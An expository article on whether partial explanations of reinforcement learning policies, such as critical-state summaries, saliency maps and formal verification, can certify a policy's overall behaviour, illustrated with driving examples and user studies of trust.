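# Whether partial explanations of a reinforcement learning policy can certify how the whole policy behaves

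## What is being explained, and what would it mean to certify it?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error to act in a series of situations. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Engineers have used reinforcement learning for games, robots, self-driving cars, power systems and medical treatment, and more recently to fine-tune large language models. For hard problems the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading the numbers inside it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such policies understandable. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on the subject in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

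Many explanations in this field are partial. They show some of the policy's decisions, or a pattern in some of them, and the reader has to infer the rest. That inference matters because anyone who has to approve a policy for use cares about everything it will do.

### A car at a crossing

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing, and once a second a program chooses whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate. The *state* is the information available to the program: the distance to the crossing, the car's speed, and the position of any pedestrian. The three options are the *actions*. After each action, the environment (the road, the car's mechanics and the pedestrian) produces a new state and a number, the *reward*. The reward is −1 for every second that passes, with a further −100 if the car hits someone. An *episode* starts when the car is 50 metres away and ends when it has passed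 the crossing or hit someone.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many formulations shrink later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 fifteen steps ahead and 0.84 seventeen steps ahead. At the crossing, γ can stay at 1, so later rewards keep their full value.

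Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the *action value* Q(s,a) as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose the car is 15 metres from the crossing, moving at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian is in the road. If the car brakes, waits and drives on, the episode lasts nine more seconds and nobody gets hurt, so Q is −9. If it holds its speed, the episode lasts two more seconds, and if the pedestrian fails to get clear three times in ten, Q is −2 − 0.3 × 100 = −32. With the crossing empty, Q might be −5 for braking and −2 for holding speed.

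A *critical state* is one where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome, like the state with the pedestrian. Which states we identify as critical depends on where the action values come from. The values above follow from stipulated facts about the crossing, but a trained policy comes, at best, with a network's estimates of Q, which may be wrong in the same states where the policy chooses badly.

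The last concept is the *state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs in the use that a claim covers. Chen and colleagues define a version of it, the occupancy distribution, by counting how often a given policy visits each state from a given spread of starting points, with later visits discounted. Changing the policy changes the distribution, even if the road, the town and its pedestrians stay the same. For example, a policy that slows down 40 metres out will hardly ever be 15 metres out at 10 metres per second.

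If the program records distance to the nearest metre up to 50, speed in whole metres per second up to 20, and the pedestrian as absent or in one of ten positions, this toy problem has 51 × 21 × 11 = 11,781 states. Adding a second pedestrian raises the number to 129,591. When the state is a camera image, no one can list all the states, let alone check what the policy does in each.

### Explanations of one decision and of the whole policy

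Saulières sorts explanations by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the policy. More commonly, explanations are divided into local and global. A *local explanation* is a simple account of what the policy does at one state and, by implication, in some region around it. One example is a counterfactual explanation, such as "The car braked because someone was in the road; if the road had been empty, it would have held its speed." Another is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a decision, though *STACHE* (2025) cautions that such maps can be unreliable.

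A global explanation is meant to describe the whole policy. One approach is to train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. This *surrogate policy* gives an action for every state, but the network may act differently. Other researchers avoid this mismatch by learning a tree or a set of rules as the policy itself. Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are understandable by design and 34 on surrogates.

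The *policy summary*, a small set of states or short clips chosen to represent a policy's behaviour, is harder to classify. Saulières groups it with explanations of the policy, and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) likewise treats demonstrations of behaviour as global explanations. This fits their purpose, but ten clips of a car at crossings show only those ten stretches of driving and suggest that the rest is similar. The word "global" describes what the designer hopes to convey rather than how much of the policy the viewer has learned anything about.

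### Four claims

A manufacturer and a passenger could both accept that "the car stops for pedestrians" and mean quite different things by it. Statements like this can express at least four different claims.

The narrowest claim is that the policy brakes in one particular state. If the policy always gives the same action for the same state, running the network once is enough to check this, and an output of "hold speed" makes the claim false. If the policy gives probabilities instead, they can be read from the output. Either way, the result applies only to that state, not to the state one metre further on. A slightly wider claim can cover a range of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a robot with an obstacle straight ahead and a bounded error in its laser range readings. A solver checks that no reading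 within the error bound makes "forward" the chosen action. This claim still concerns only the policy's actions, not their outcomes. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust in this sense at every step and still reach an unsafe state because errors compound.

The claim that policy A is better than policy B is about averages, so it needs a measure of success and a distribution of situations. At the point 15 metres out, suppose one policy always brakes and another never does. If a share p of episodes involves a pedestrian, braking has an expected return of −5 − 4p and holding speed has one of −2 − 30p. Holding speed is better whenever p is below about 11.5 per cent, although it hits three in ten of the pedestrians it meets. If the penalty for a collision rises to 1,000, the threshold drops to about 1 per cent. Which policy is better therefore depends on the reward and on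 how common pedestrians are, and the better policy is not necessarily safe. A single episode in which B does better than A would refute the much stronger claim that A does at least as well everywhere, but not the claim that A is better on average.

The next claim is that the policy fails less than once in N episodes under a given state distribution. Testers check this by counting failures in episodes drawn independently from that distribution. How much one failure counts against the claim depends on how many episodes they ran. If N is 1,000 and the claim is true, the chance of any failure in the first ten episodes is at most about 1 per cent, so a failure there is strong evidence against the claim. But one failure in 100,000 episodes is far fewer than the 100 expected at a rate of one in 1,000.

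The strongest claim is that the policy never fails from any state in a given set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the common aim of policy verification as proving that, from every starting state in the set, the policy operating in some environment produces only trajectories (the runs of states and actions that follow from a start) that meet a specification. A single genuine counterexample, however rare, disproves the claim, and the most one can do then is shrink the set and try again.

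ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates the difference between checking single decisions and checking the behaviour they produce. Its designers computed a huge table of turn advisories from a model of states, actions and rewards, and a later proposal compressed the table into 45 neural networks. The policy was not learned by trial and error, but it maps states to actions as a policy learned that way does. Much of the research on it has checked single decisions, for example whether the networks command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead checked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They searched backwards from near-collisions and usually took less than a minute to find a path leading to one.

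In one of these cases, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back toward that path. Evaluators commonly compare the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without such a system. Bak and Tran observe that a system can do well on this comparison and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

They also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, drawing encounters uniformly from the operating range. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 unsafe paths, or one in 88,000. When the vertical gap was closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07 per batch, or roughly one in 21 million, so most batches of these encounters would contain no failures. The claim that fewer than one in a million of these encounters fail fits the data well, but the claim that none ever fail is false.

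### Proof, statistical bound and judgement

To *certify* a property is to establish that it holds over a stated set of states, either by proof or with a stated probability of error. A proof covers every state in the set, including those nobody has examined. If there is a counterexample in the set, the proof contains a mistake or one of its assumptions is false.

A statistical bound is based on a sample and includes a failure rate and a confidence level, which are easy to confuse. A bound of "fewer than one failure in 1,000 episodes, with 95 per cent confidence" allows the policy to fail occasionally. The confidence level means that the method would produce a false bound, because of an unlucky sample, at most 5 per cent of the time. A correct bound is therefore compatible with either an observed failure or a long run without one.

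The third kind of support is a person's informed judgement, which most explanations are designed to improve. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that no one can examine what a robot would do in every state. It proposes showing people the states where, by the policy's own estimates, the choice of action matters most, so that they can decide whether to use the policy and when to take over. In one of its examples, a self-driving car treats an empty crosswalk as a critical place to stop. A prospective passenger who sees this can recognise the mistake and decline the ride, even if no one has written a rule about empty crosswalks. This is an advantage over a proof, which can establish only what somebody thought to specify. But the passenger's judgement comes with no error rate and does not certify anything.

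A statistic alone has the opposite weakness. Huang and colleagues imagine telling a passenger that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. The passenger learns about the car's average performance, but not which situations it still cannot handle. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses a similar figure to argue that any inference from past miles to future ones holds only while conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them, the old record may no longer apply.

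### Why a proof needs a model of the environment

Proof largely avoids this last difficulty for claims about single actions, because the solver needs only the network and the set of inputs. Claims about outcomes also depend on the environment. A car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in about 7 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. On ice, where it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres and stops ten metres past the start of the crossing, even though the policy and its action are the same. A proof that the car stops in time therefore depends on some account of the brakes and the road as well as on the policy.

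*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes this as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The output is either "yes" or "no" with a counterexample. A "yes" holds for the environment in the model. Bak and Tran obtained a "yes" for the aircraft after restricting its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Their proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It assumes that the intruder flies straight, that the sensors are perfect and that the aircraft obeys each advisory at once. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and Bak and Tran state that the safety of this version does not carry over to the original. When they tested speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1.

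Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measured what happens when the model no longer fits the system. Their simulated agent follows a simple hand-written control rule towards a waypoint, which it locates with a noisy sensor. They built a model of the system from sampled sensor errors, and a checking program calculated that the agent's chance of success was at least 58 per cent. The agent succeeded every time in four tests under the modelled conditions, so the guarantee was correct but cautious. They then added a constant offset to the sensor error, leaving the control rule unchanged. The success rate was 50.5 per cent with an offset of 2.45 units, which is below the guaranteed minimum, and 2.5 per cent with an offset of 3.

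For city traffic, even writing the model is difficult. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter at rush hour. Verification usually deals with this by letting the model include more behaviour than could really occur, but they expect that in traffic this would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Marzari and colleagues report that most verification methods still assume that the dynamics, the rule for how each state leads to the next, are known or accurately approximated. Testing in simulation has a similar dependence, because its conclusions are only as good as the match between the sampled conditions and the real ones.

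Someone with a trained policy and a partial explanation of it may want to make a claim about the states the explanation leaves out. The explanation might be a handful of critical states, a chart of which features mattered, or an account of one decision. The claim might be that this policy is better than another, that it rarely fails in its intended use, or that it never fails from a certain set of starting points. Which of these claims does the explanation support, and is the support a proof, a statistical bound or a better-informed judgement? If the explanation is not enough by itself, what else would they have to know about the policy or its environment for the claim to follow?

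## Which states does a critical-state summary show, and which does it miss?

A policy that drives a car for an hour passes through thousands of states, and in most of them its choice of action matters very little. A critical-state summary is meant to pick out the few where it matters a lot. Typically, a program runs the policy, scores each state the policy reaches, and keeps some of the highest-scoring ones. The states a viewer sees depend heavily on how the program calculates the score.

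### Scores that come from the policy

Huang and colleagues propose two scores. One uses only the policy's action probabilities. If the policy brakes with probability 0.98 and takes each of two other actions with probability 0.01, its choice is nearly settled. If all three actions have probability one third, it is choosing at random. Entropy measures this spread:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.11 in the first case and 1.10 in the second. A state counts as critical if its entropy is below a chosen threshold.

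This works only if the policy acts randomly where the action hardly matters. Ordinary training does little to encourage such randomness and can produce a policy that picks one action with near certainty everywhere, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

Their other score uses action values. It is the gap between the best action and the average action:

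maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a)

where |A| is the number of actions. At the pedestrian crossing described earlier, braking for the pedestrian was worth −9 and holding speed −32. If these are the only two actions, the average is −20.5 and the score is 11.5. With the crossing empty, the values were −5 and −2, and the score is only 1.5. Those were true values, however, whereas Huang and colleagues take Q from a network trained alongside the policy. They found this score more reliable than entropy in practice, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of its environment. For example, if a simulator cuts every steering command to some maximum, the policy can spread its probability over many commands beyond the maximum, all of which have the same effect.

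Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 timesteps in a highway simulator, where it controlled only the steering, and kept the most critical 10 per cent of states. Many of these 1,000 states were likely to be near-duplicates, so the researchers grouped them into ten clusters by the activity they produced in the network's last hidden layer. They then showed the viewer the most critical state from each cluster, which made ten states out of 10,000.

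Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

A single frame tells a viewer little, so the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm collects short clips. In experiments, it kept a list of up to five clips over 50 games of a version of Pac-Man. Once the list was full, a new state could replace the lowest-scoring state on it by scoring higher. Each clip showed the chosen state with the 29 states before it and the ten after it.

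The most important moments of a game often look alike, and all five clips might show Pac-Man escaping from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares a new state only with the most similar state in the summary. For example, if the summary contains an escape that scores 30 and a power pellet that scores 12, a second escape might score 20. Plain HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet with the new escape if the pellet had the lowest score in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two escapes, rejects the new one and keeps the pellet. But this rule can also exclude new kinds of scene. If a scene unlike anything in the summary scores 20 and its nearest neighbour is the escape at 30, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects it and keeps the lower-scoring pellet.

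With two actions, the gap between best and worst (Amir and Amir's score) is always twice the gap between best and average (Huang and colleagues' score), so the two scores rank states identically. With many actions, they can differ widely. Suppose 199 of 200 steering angles are worth 10 and one, which hits a wall, is worth −90. Amir and Amir's score is 100, but the average value is 9.5, so Huang and colleagues' score is 0.5. If instead 199 angles are worth −90 and one is worth 10, the scores are 100 and 99.5. Huang and colleagues' score therefore better reflects how precisely the agent must act. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many actions, since a policy would never consider the worst one.

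Some rules select states for reasons other than high stakes. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, find the most likely paths between states under the policy, group states that are well connected by these paths, and select states that many of the paths out of a group pass through. In a grid of four rooms, the groups are roughly the rooms and the selected states are the doors. These states show the viewer where the policy is heading. The method doesn't use action values, so errors in them don't affect the selection, but it also gives no priority to states where a mistake would be disastrous. In large problems, it covers only states within a fixed number of moves of a starting point.

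### Scores that come from the outcome

The action values in these scores are predictions. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the rewards the policy actually receives. It records episodes with their final rewards and trains a separate model to predict the reward from the episode. The model has a component that captures similarities between timesteps and between episodes, followed by a linear regression whose weights indicate which timesteps matter most to the prediction. In Pong, the method highlighted the moments in a winning game when the policy hit a ball its opponent could barely reach, and the last few steps of a losing game, when the policy missed.

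EDGE needs only the states, actions and rewards, but it learns from association. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead intervenes on the policy's actions. It trains a second network, the mask, which at each step either lets the policy act or replaces its action with a different one chosen at random. The mask learns to intervene as often as possible while keeping the average return close to the original policy's. In Pong, it can intervene while the ball is travelling away, but not when the ball is about to reach the paddle. A state's importance is the probability that the mask lets the policy act there. Across ten games, masking changed the average return by 5.17 per cent on average and by at most 14.98 per cent.

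To compare StateMask with other methods, Cheng and colleagues adapted a test from EDGE. They rank the steps of a recorded episode, take the top 10 to 40 per cent, and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the episode up to the start of that run, take random actions until it ends, and then let the policy finish. If the run has length l in an episode of length L, and the final reward changes by d out of a maximum possible change of d_max, the score is

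log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

Suppose random actions for ten steps out of 200 turn a win into a loss, the largest possible change. The score is log 1 − log 0.05, or about 3.0. If the same change takes 40 steps, the score falls to 1.6. A high score therefore means a short run of steps has a large effect. StateMask scored highest in all ten games, and *RICE* (2024) reports similar scores from a redesign that trains more efficiently. Cheng and colleagues call this measure fidelity, though the word more often means how well an explanation's predictions match what the policy does.

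The score does not show whether the method missed a critical state. If an episode contains two dangerous moments and the method finds only one, the test randomises the actions there and records a large effect, but never tests the other. Grushin, Woods and colleagues argue in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier tests in general have this problem, because they penalise states wrongly marked as critical but tend to ignore critical states given a low criticality score.

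Finding the states that a summary misses requires a measure of criticality that applies to every state. Grushin and colleagues define *true criticality* as the expected return if the policy continues as usual, minus the expected return if the next n actions are random. They estimate it by running the environment forward many times from the same point, which requires a simulator that can return to that point and is too slow to do while the policy is in use. Each run can stop early because discounting makes distant rewards small, but by their formula, keeping the expected error from stopping early below 1 per cent still takes 459 steps per run when γ = 0.99.

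They then compare true criticality with a score that needs less computation and is based on the policy's outputs, much like the scores above. They use the relationship to estimate a *safety margin*, which is the number of random actions the policy can probably withstand before it loses more than a tolerable amount. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47 per cent of one policy's losses fell within the 5 per cent of moments with the smallest margins. This is far better than chance, and a person watching only those moments might prevent almost half of the losses. The other 53 per cent happened at moments with larger estimated margins.

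### States lost along the way

Even with perfect scores, a summary would omit every state that did not come up while the program was running the policy, because those states have no score and no later step of the selection can recover them. If a situation arises in one game out of 1,000, the chance of meeting it at least once in 50 games is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent.

The cut-off then removes most of the states that did come up. Huang and colleagues keep a fixed share of the states, however much danger there was. The top 10 per cent of an uneventful drive includes states where almost nothing is at stake, while the summary of a difficult drive with 1,500 dangerous states leaves out at least 500 of them. HIGHLIGHTS also misses states because of its timing. After choosing a state, it waits 50 steps before considering another, to prevent overlapping clips. The clip covers the first ten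 of those steps. The algorithm cannot choose any of the next 39 states, however important, and the viewer sees one only if it falls within the 29 states before a later choice.

Clustering hides further differences. If 1,000 states are split into ten clusters, each cluster contains 100 states on average, and the viewer sees only the one with the highest score, where the estimates favour one action most decisively. Suppose one cluster consists of red lights. In most of its states the light is clear and the estimates strongly favour stopping, but in a few the sun is behind the light and the values for stopping and going are close. The summary will show a clear light. A viewer who concludes that the car stops at red lights has seen only the easiest case and cannot know about the others.

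The clusters also depend on what the network has learned to distinguish. If dry tarmac and ice produce nearly the same activity in its last layer, the program will put them in the same cluster and may show only dry tarmac.

### Black ice

More clips or a longer run would reduce all these losses, but might not help with a dangerous state if the policy's own estimates don't reflect the danger.

Suppose a car reaches a red light and can stop or go. Its network estimates a value of 10 for stopping and −90 for going. The average is −40, so Huang and colleagues' score, the highest value minus the average, is 50. Later, the car reaches a bend covered in black ice, where it can slow down or keep its speed. The network estimates 8 for slowing down and 7.5 for keeping speed, which gives an average of 7.75 and a score of 0.25. But a car that keeps its speed leaves the road, so the true values are 8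 and −90, which give a score of 49.

With true values, the two states would rank almost equally. With the network's estimates, the red light scores 200 times as high, and the summary will leave out the ice unless nearly everything else on the drive is trivial. Using the gap between the best and worst actions doesn't help, since that gap is 100 for the red light and 0.5 for the ice. Entropy also fails if the policy's probabilities follow its estimates. Under a common form of entropy-seeking training, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(Q/α), where α sets the size of the entropy bonus. With α = 1, the policy slows down on the ice with probability 0.62 and keeps its speed with probability 0.38. The entropy is 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two actions, so the choice looks unimportant even though the car crashes there more than one time in three.

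The score also cannot show whether the policy makes the right decision. A policy that always takes the action with the higher estimate would slow down and be safe, though by a tiny margin. If the two estimates were swapped, it would always keep its speed and crash, but the score would still be 0.25.

The opposite mistake, exaggerating a danger, is much easier to catch. At the empty crosswalk in Huang and colleagues' example, suppose the policy's estimates are 8 for stopping and −90 for going, when the true values are 8 and 9. The crosswalk's score is then 49 instead of 0.5, which puts it at the top of the list, where a passenger can see the error. Selecting states by estimated stakes still hides underestimated dangers, which are usually more serious for a claim about safety.

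Amir and Amir write that low-quality policies may fail to identify states that people would consider important. Summaries are therefore least dependable for poorly trained policies, which most need inspection.

### Noticing what is absent

Huang and colleagues call an omitted state of this sort a false negative, and they expect the viewer to notice the omission. Someone who sees red lights, pedestrians and merging lorries, but no ice, can infer that the policy does not treat ice as critical. She can then refuse to use the car, or take control when the road freezes.

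They support this by considering three kinds of state that can come up during a drive. If the passenger does not consider a state critical, she does not mind what the car does. If both she and the policy consider it critical, she has already seen and approved the policy's action. If only she considers it critical, she should take over immediately. The argument is meant to cover ice even though nobody showed it to her.

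She has seen only ten of the 1,000 states in the policy's most critical 10 per cent. She has not approved the other 990, and she cannot tell whether ice is among them. The summary might omit ice because the policy's estimates don't reflect its danger, but ice might equally have fallen just below the cut-off, shared a cluster with a more critical state, or never come up.

How much she should read into the absence of ice depends on how likely an icy state was to appear in the summary if the estimates reflected the danger of ice. Suppose that probability is q, and that an icy state would never appear otherwise. Seeing no ice then multiplies the odds that the estimates are wrong by 1/(1 − q). If the test drive was in January and q is 0.9, the odds increase tenfold, and she has good reason to worry. If it was mostly in summer and q is 0.1, they increase by only 11 per cent. To know which applies,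 she needs to know where and when the program ran the policy and how it selected the states, and she can't learn this from the ten clips.

She also has to think of ice, and of every other hazard that might be missing. Then she has to recognise it on the road in time to act, although black ice is hard to see. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places a considerable mental burden on users, who must know the task and generalise correctly from a few examples to everything else the policy treats as critical. They tried this on volunteers, with mixed results. They propose studying how people generalise and showing them extra states, critical or not, to correct their mistakes.

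### Which rules would find the ice?

EDGE does not use the policy's estimates, so it could in principle do better. If the policy always slows down on the icy bend and gets home safely, the recorded rewards don't show what would have happened at full speed, so a model that predicts rewards can't learn it. If the policy sometimes crashes there and the recordings include a crash, EDGE can link the bend to the lost reward. It can therefore find recorded mistakes, but not correct decisions that the policy nearly got wrong.

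StateMask can find such a decision because its mask tries the other action. On the ice, that action lowers the return by 98, so if icy bends are common, the mask will learn not to intervene there. If only one trip in 10,000 includes an icy bend, intervening there lowers the average return by about 0.01. When a normal trip returns 10, that is 0.1 per cent, far smaller than the changes in return that Cheng and colleagues' masks caused in most games. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the mask treat the bend as important.

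The mask can also miss important states when the policy makes a wrong decision in one of them. If the policy always keeps its speed on the ice, intervening there saves the car and gains 98, while intervening at a red light on the same trip loses 100. A mask that does both changes the total reward by only 2 and may rate both states as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues list this cancellation between states that raise the final reward and states that lower it among the limits of their method.

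True criticality scores states one at a time, so nothing can cancel in this way. For a policy that slows down on the ice, the return is 8, and one random action reduces it to an average of −41. The drop of 49 matches the score that the true values gave earlier. But for a policy that keeps its speed, the return is −90, and a random action improves it by 49. A list of the largest drops would put this state at the bottom. Ranking states by the size of the change in either direction would correct this.

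The safety margin, however, comes from the state's easily computed score and the true criticality of other states with similar scores, not from simulating the state itself. If 999 out of 1,000 states that score around 0.25 are harmless, it is correct to say with high confidence that a state with this score can tolerate an error. That statement allows for rare exceptions, such as the ice.

All three methods also depend on where the rewards come from. Perhaps the network estimated 7.5 for keeping speed because its training simulator had no ice, and the estimate was right in that simulator. Running the same simulator again would reproduce the error. To correct it, someone has to supply a more accurate model of the road or test the car on an icy road.

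Amir and Amir suggest combining scores from several policies. If one policy out of five has accurate values on the ice and the others give a score of 0.25, the average is 10, which might be enough to include the bend in the summary. Combining scores helps when the policies make different mistakes, but five policies trained in the same ice-free simulator will probably all make the same mistake on the ice.

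More recent work has moved away from selecting states for their high stakes. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) selects the clips from which one could best reconstruct the policy. In one version, a set of models estimates the policy's action values from all the recorded trajectories, and another set estimates them from the clips in a candidate summary. A summary is better when the two sets of estimates are closer. Another version trains a model to imitate the policy from the clips alone and measures how much probability it gives to the policy's actual choices elsewhere. Both versions can include a state because the policy's behaviour there is hard to guess, even if its estimated stakes are low. If the car does something on ice that nobody would predict from its driving on dry roads, the summary may show the ice. But the aim is to reproduce the policy,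 including its mistakes, so a perfect reconstruction of the action values would contain 8 and 7.5.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses no score. It records 50 episodes, converts every observation and action into a text caption, and uses a large language model to describe the policy's behaviour. No state is discarded for having a low action-value gap, and the description can mention weaknesses, such as a policy for avoiding moving obstacles that sometimes took needlessly long routes when the obstacles were close together. The method still covers only states that came up in the 50 episodes and features that the captions mention. If the captions describe the road's shape and traffic but not its surface, the language model has no way to detect ice. The method also generates ten descriptions and selects one of middling typicality, to balance general statements against particular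 detail, so a remark about one unusual bend might be lost.

None of these 2025 methods reliably finds the ice. Saulières, whose survey appeared in October 2026 but covers work up to 2024, counts 29 works on policy summaries, and some of the older ones address parts of the problem more directly. Frost and colleagues (2022) start the policy in states it did not encounter in training, which widens the range of states the viewer might see. Kazak and colleagues (2019) check the network against a written requirement and, if it violates the requirement, show the user a state where that happens. For the car, the requirement might be that it never enters an icy bend at more than 20 kilometres per hour. The search does not depend on the network's estimate of the stakes and can find states the policy has never visited, but someone has to think of ice before they can write the requirement.

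## Do people judge a policy better after seeing a summary?

A summary's effect depends on what people conclude from it. One that omits the icy bend does little harm if the viewer knows not to rely on the car when the road freezes. Researchers have tested what people conclude by showing summaries to volunteers and giving them tasks. Some volunteers rank policies, some predict what a policy will do in states they have not seen, and a few look for the cause of odd behaviour. Ranking is easy to score, but it has little bearing on claims about the whole policy. If two cars both skid on ice, a viewer can pick the better one every time without knowing about the skid. Prediction and fault-finding do test what viewers know about the states left out of the summary.

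### Picking the better policy

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man policies for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The policies then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. People saw summaries of two policies, with the scores hidden, and earned ten cents each time they correctly chose the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. A second experiment, with 48 people, confirmed the advantage over random clips. The more varied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries helped people even more on the hardest pair, the two weaker policies.

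People often chose a policy for weak reasons. Many rejected the 200-game policy because one clip showed a ghost catching it. They were right to reject it, but ghosts eventually catch every Pac-Man, and one capture is little evidence of how often it happens. Clips from the start of play misled people in the easiest comparison, apparently because the best policy took more risks early and looked likely to die soon. Amir and Amir suggest telling viewers how likely each situation is.

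In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with neural networks and added saliency maps to some of the clips. Each of their 133 participants made three comparisons. Without saliency maps, people got an average of 2.1 right with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 1.63 with random clips, while guessing would give 1.5. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also helped people name the objects that mattered most to each policy's strategy. The saliency maps made no significant difference to either task, and most people did not mention them when explaining their answers.

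Huber and colleagues use the comparison task to measure *appropriate trust*, or trust that matches what a system can do. The task is a weak measure of such trust. If two policies fail in 10 and 20 per cent of games, and a viewer believes they fail in 1 and 2 per cent, she will choose correctly but still trust both far too much.

How much people like a summary is an even weaker measure. Admoni and colleagues compared their written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips in a study of 192 people, and 75.5 per cent preferred the text. The participants then had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different policies, and the text gave them no significant advantage. For one policy, readers of the text were more confident than viewers of the clips but not significantly more accurate. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found the reverse with game images altered so that the policy would choose a different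 action. These images raised people's average score on a test of understanding from 0.8 to 1.65, but the people who saw them were no more satisfied than those who did not.

### Knowing when to take over

Huang and colleagues came closer to real use by asking people whether they would take control from a policy in particular states. For their Pong study, they assembled sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one flaw, and divided 72 people into six groups. One group saw a correct set, one saw a set with a wrong action, one saw a set missing a critical state, and two saw sets that included a non-critical state. The last group learned only that the policy wins 95 per cent of the time.

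The wrong action had a large effect. Compared with people who saw the correct set, those who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. Each difference had a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 times.

The missing state did not significantly lower the ratings. The set showed the policy returning one ball correctly but left out balls coming from above, which it would probably miss. People who saw sets with a missing or unnecessary state said somewhat more often that they would take control at critical moments, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, noticing one gap in a game as simple as Pong should be much easier than noticing that ten pictures of traffic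 include no ice. Huang and colleagues suggest that the game's simplicity made people give the policy the benefit of the doubt. But their argument that a passenger will take over in critical states missing from the summary requires people to doubt the policy in those states.

Their driving study used two trained policies and 60 people in three groups. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw a minute of driving, and the third saw random states. The better policy crashed once per 700 timesteps and the worse one once per 640. Counting crashes would be a slow way to tell them apart. If crashes are independent, it would take about 670,000 timesteps of each policy for the expected difference in crash rates to reach twice its standard error.

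People who saw the critical states chose to take control from the worse policy more often than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. People also trusted the better policy more, but not significantly. The ten states contained clues unrelated to counting crashes. Two of the worse policy's states were not really critical, and its states came from simpler traffic on average.

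The small p-value suggests that other people would react in much the same way to these two sets of ten states. But everyone judged the same pair of policies, so the result can't show how often critical states would expose the worse policy in other pairs. The Pac-Man studies have the same weakness, because each used only three policies.

### Predicting what the policy does elsewhere

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked 147 people to predict a policy's actions in nine states outside its summary. People did better than guessing but were wrong more often than right. For a policy that chose drugs for a simulated HIV patient, they predicted 33 or 45 per cent of actions correctly, depending on the kind of summary, while guessing would give 25 per cent. For a policy that moved around a grid of coloured squares, they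 predicted 37 or 38 per cent correctly, while guessing would give 20 per cent.

The summaries contained more information than people used. Given the same summaries, computer programs with a suitable method of inference predicted 67 to 100 per cent of the same actions. On the grid, people who said they had worked out the policy's goal scored 66 per cent, while those who looked for similar states and copied the action scored 27 per cent.

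Narayan (2025) also found that people who reasoned about a robot's rewards and costs tended to predict its path best. In this thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, posted online in August 2026, 39 participants watched demonstrations, took practice tests with feedback, and then predicted the robot's whole path in new layouts. Asking them to explain their answers or correct mistaken paths did not significantly improve their predictions. Participants did worse on the task where the routes were closer in cost.

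A viewer who infers the policy's aim can predict its actions in situations much further from the examples than one who copies the examples, but must assume that the policy pursues the same aim competently everywhere. This assumption held for the robots in Narayan's study and the policy on Lage and colleagues' grid, which acted optimally for their rewards. But a trained network may drive safely towards its destination on dry roads and go off the road on ice.

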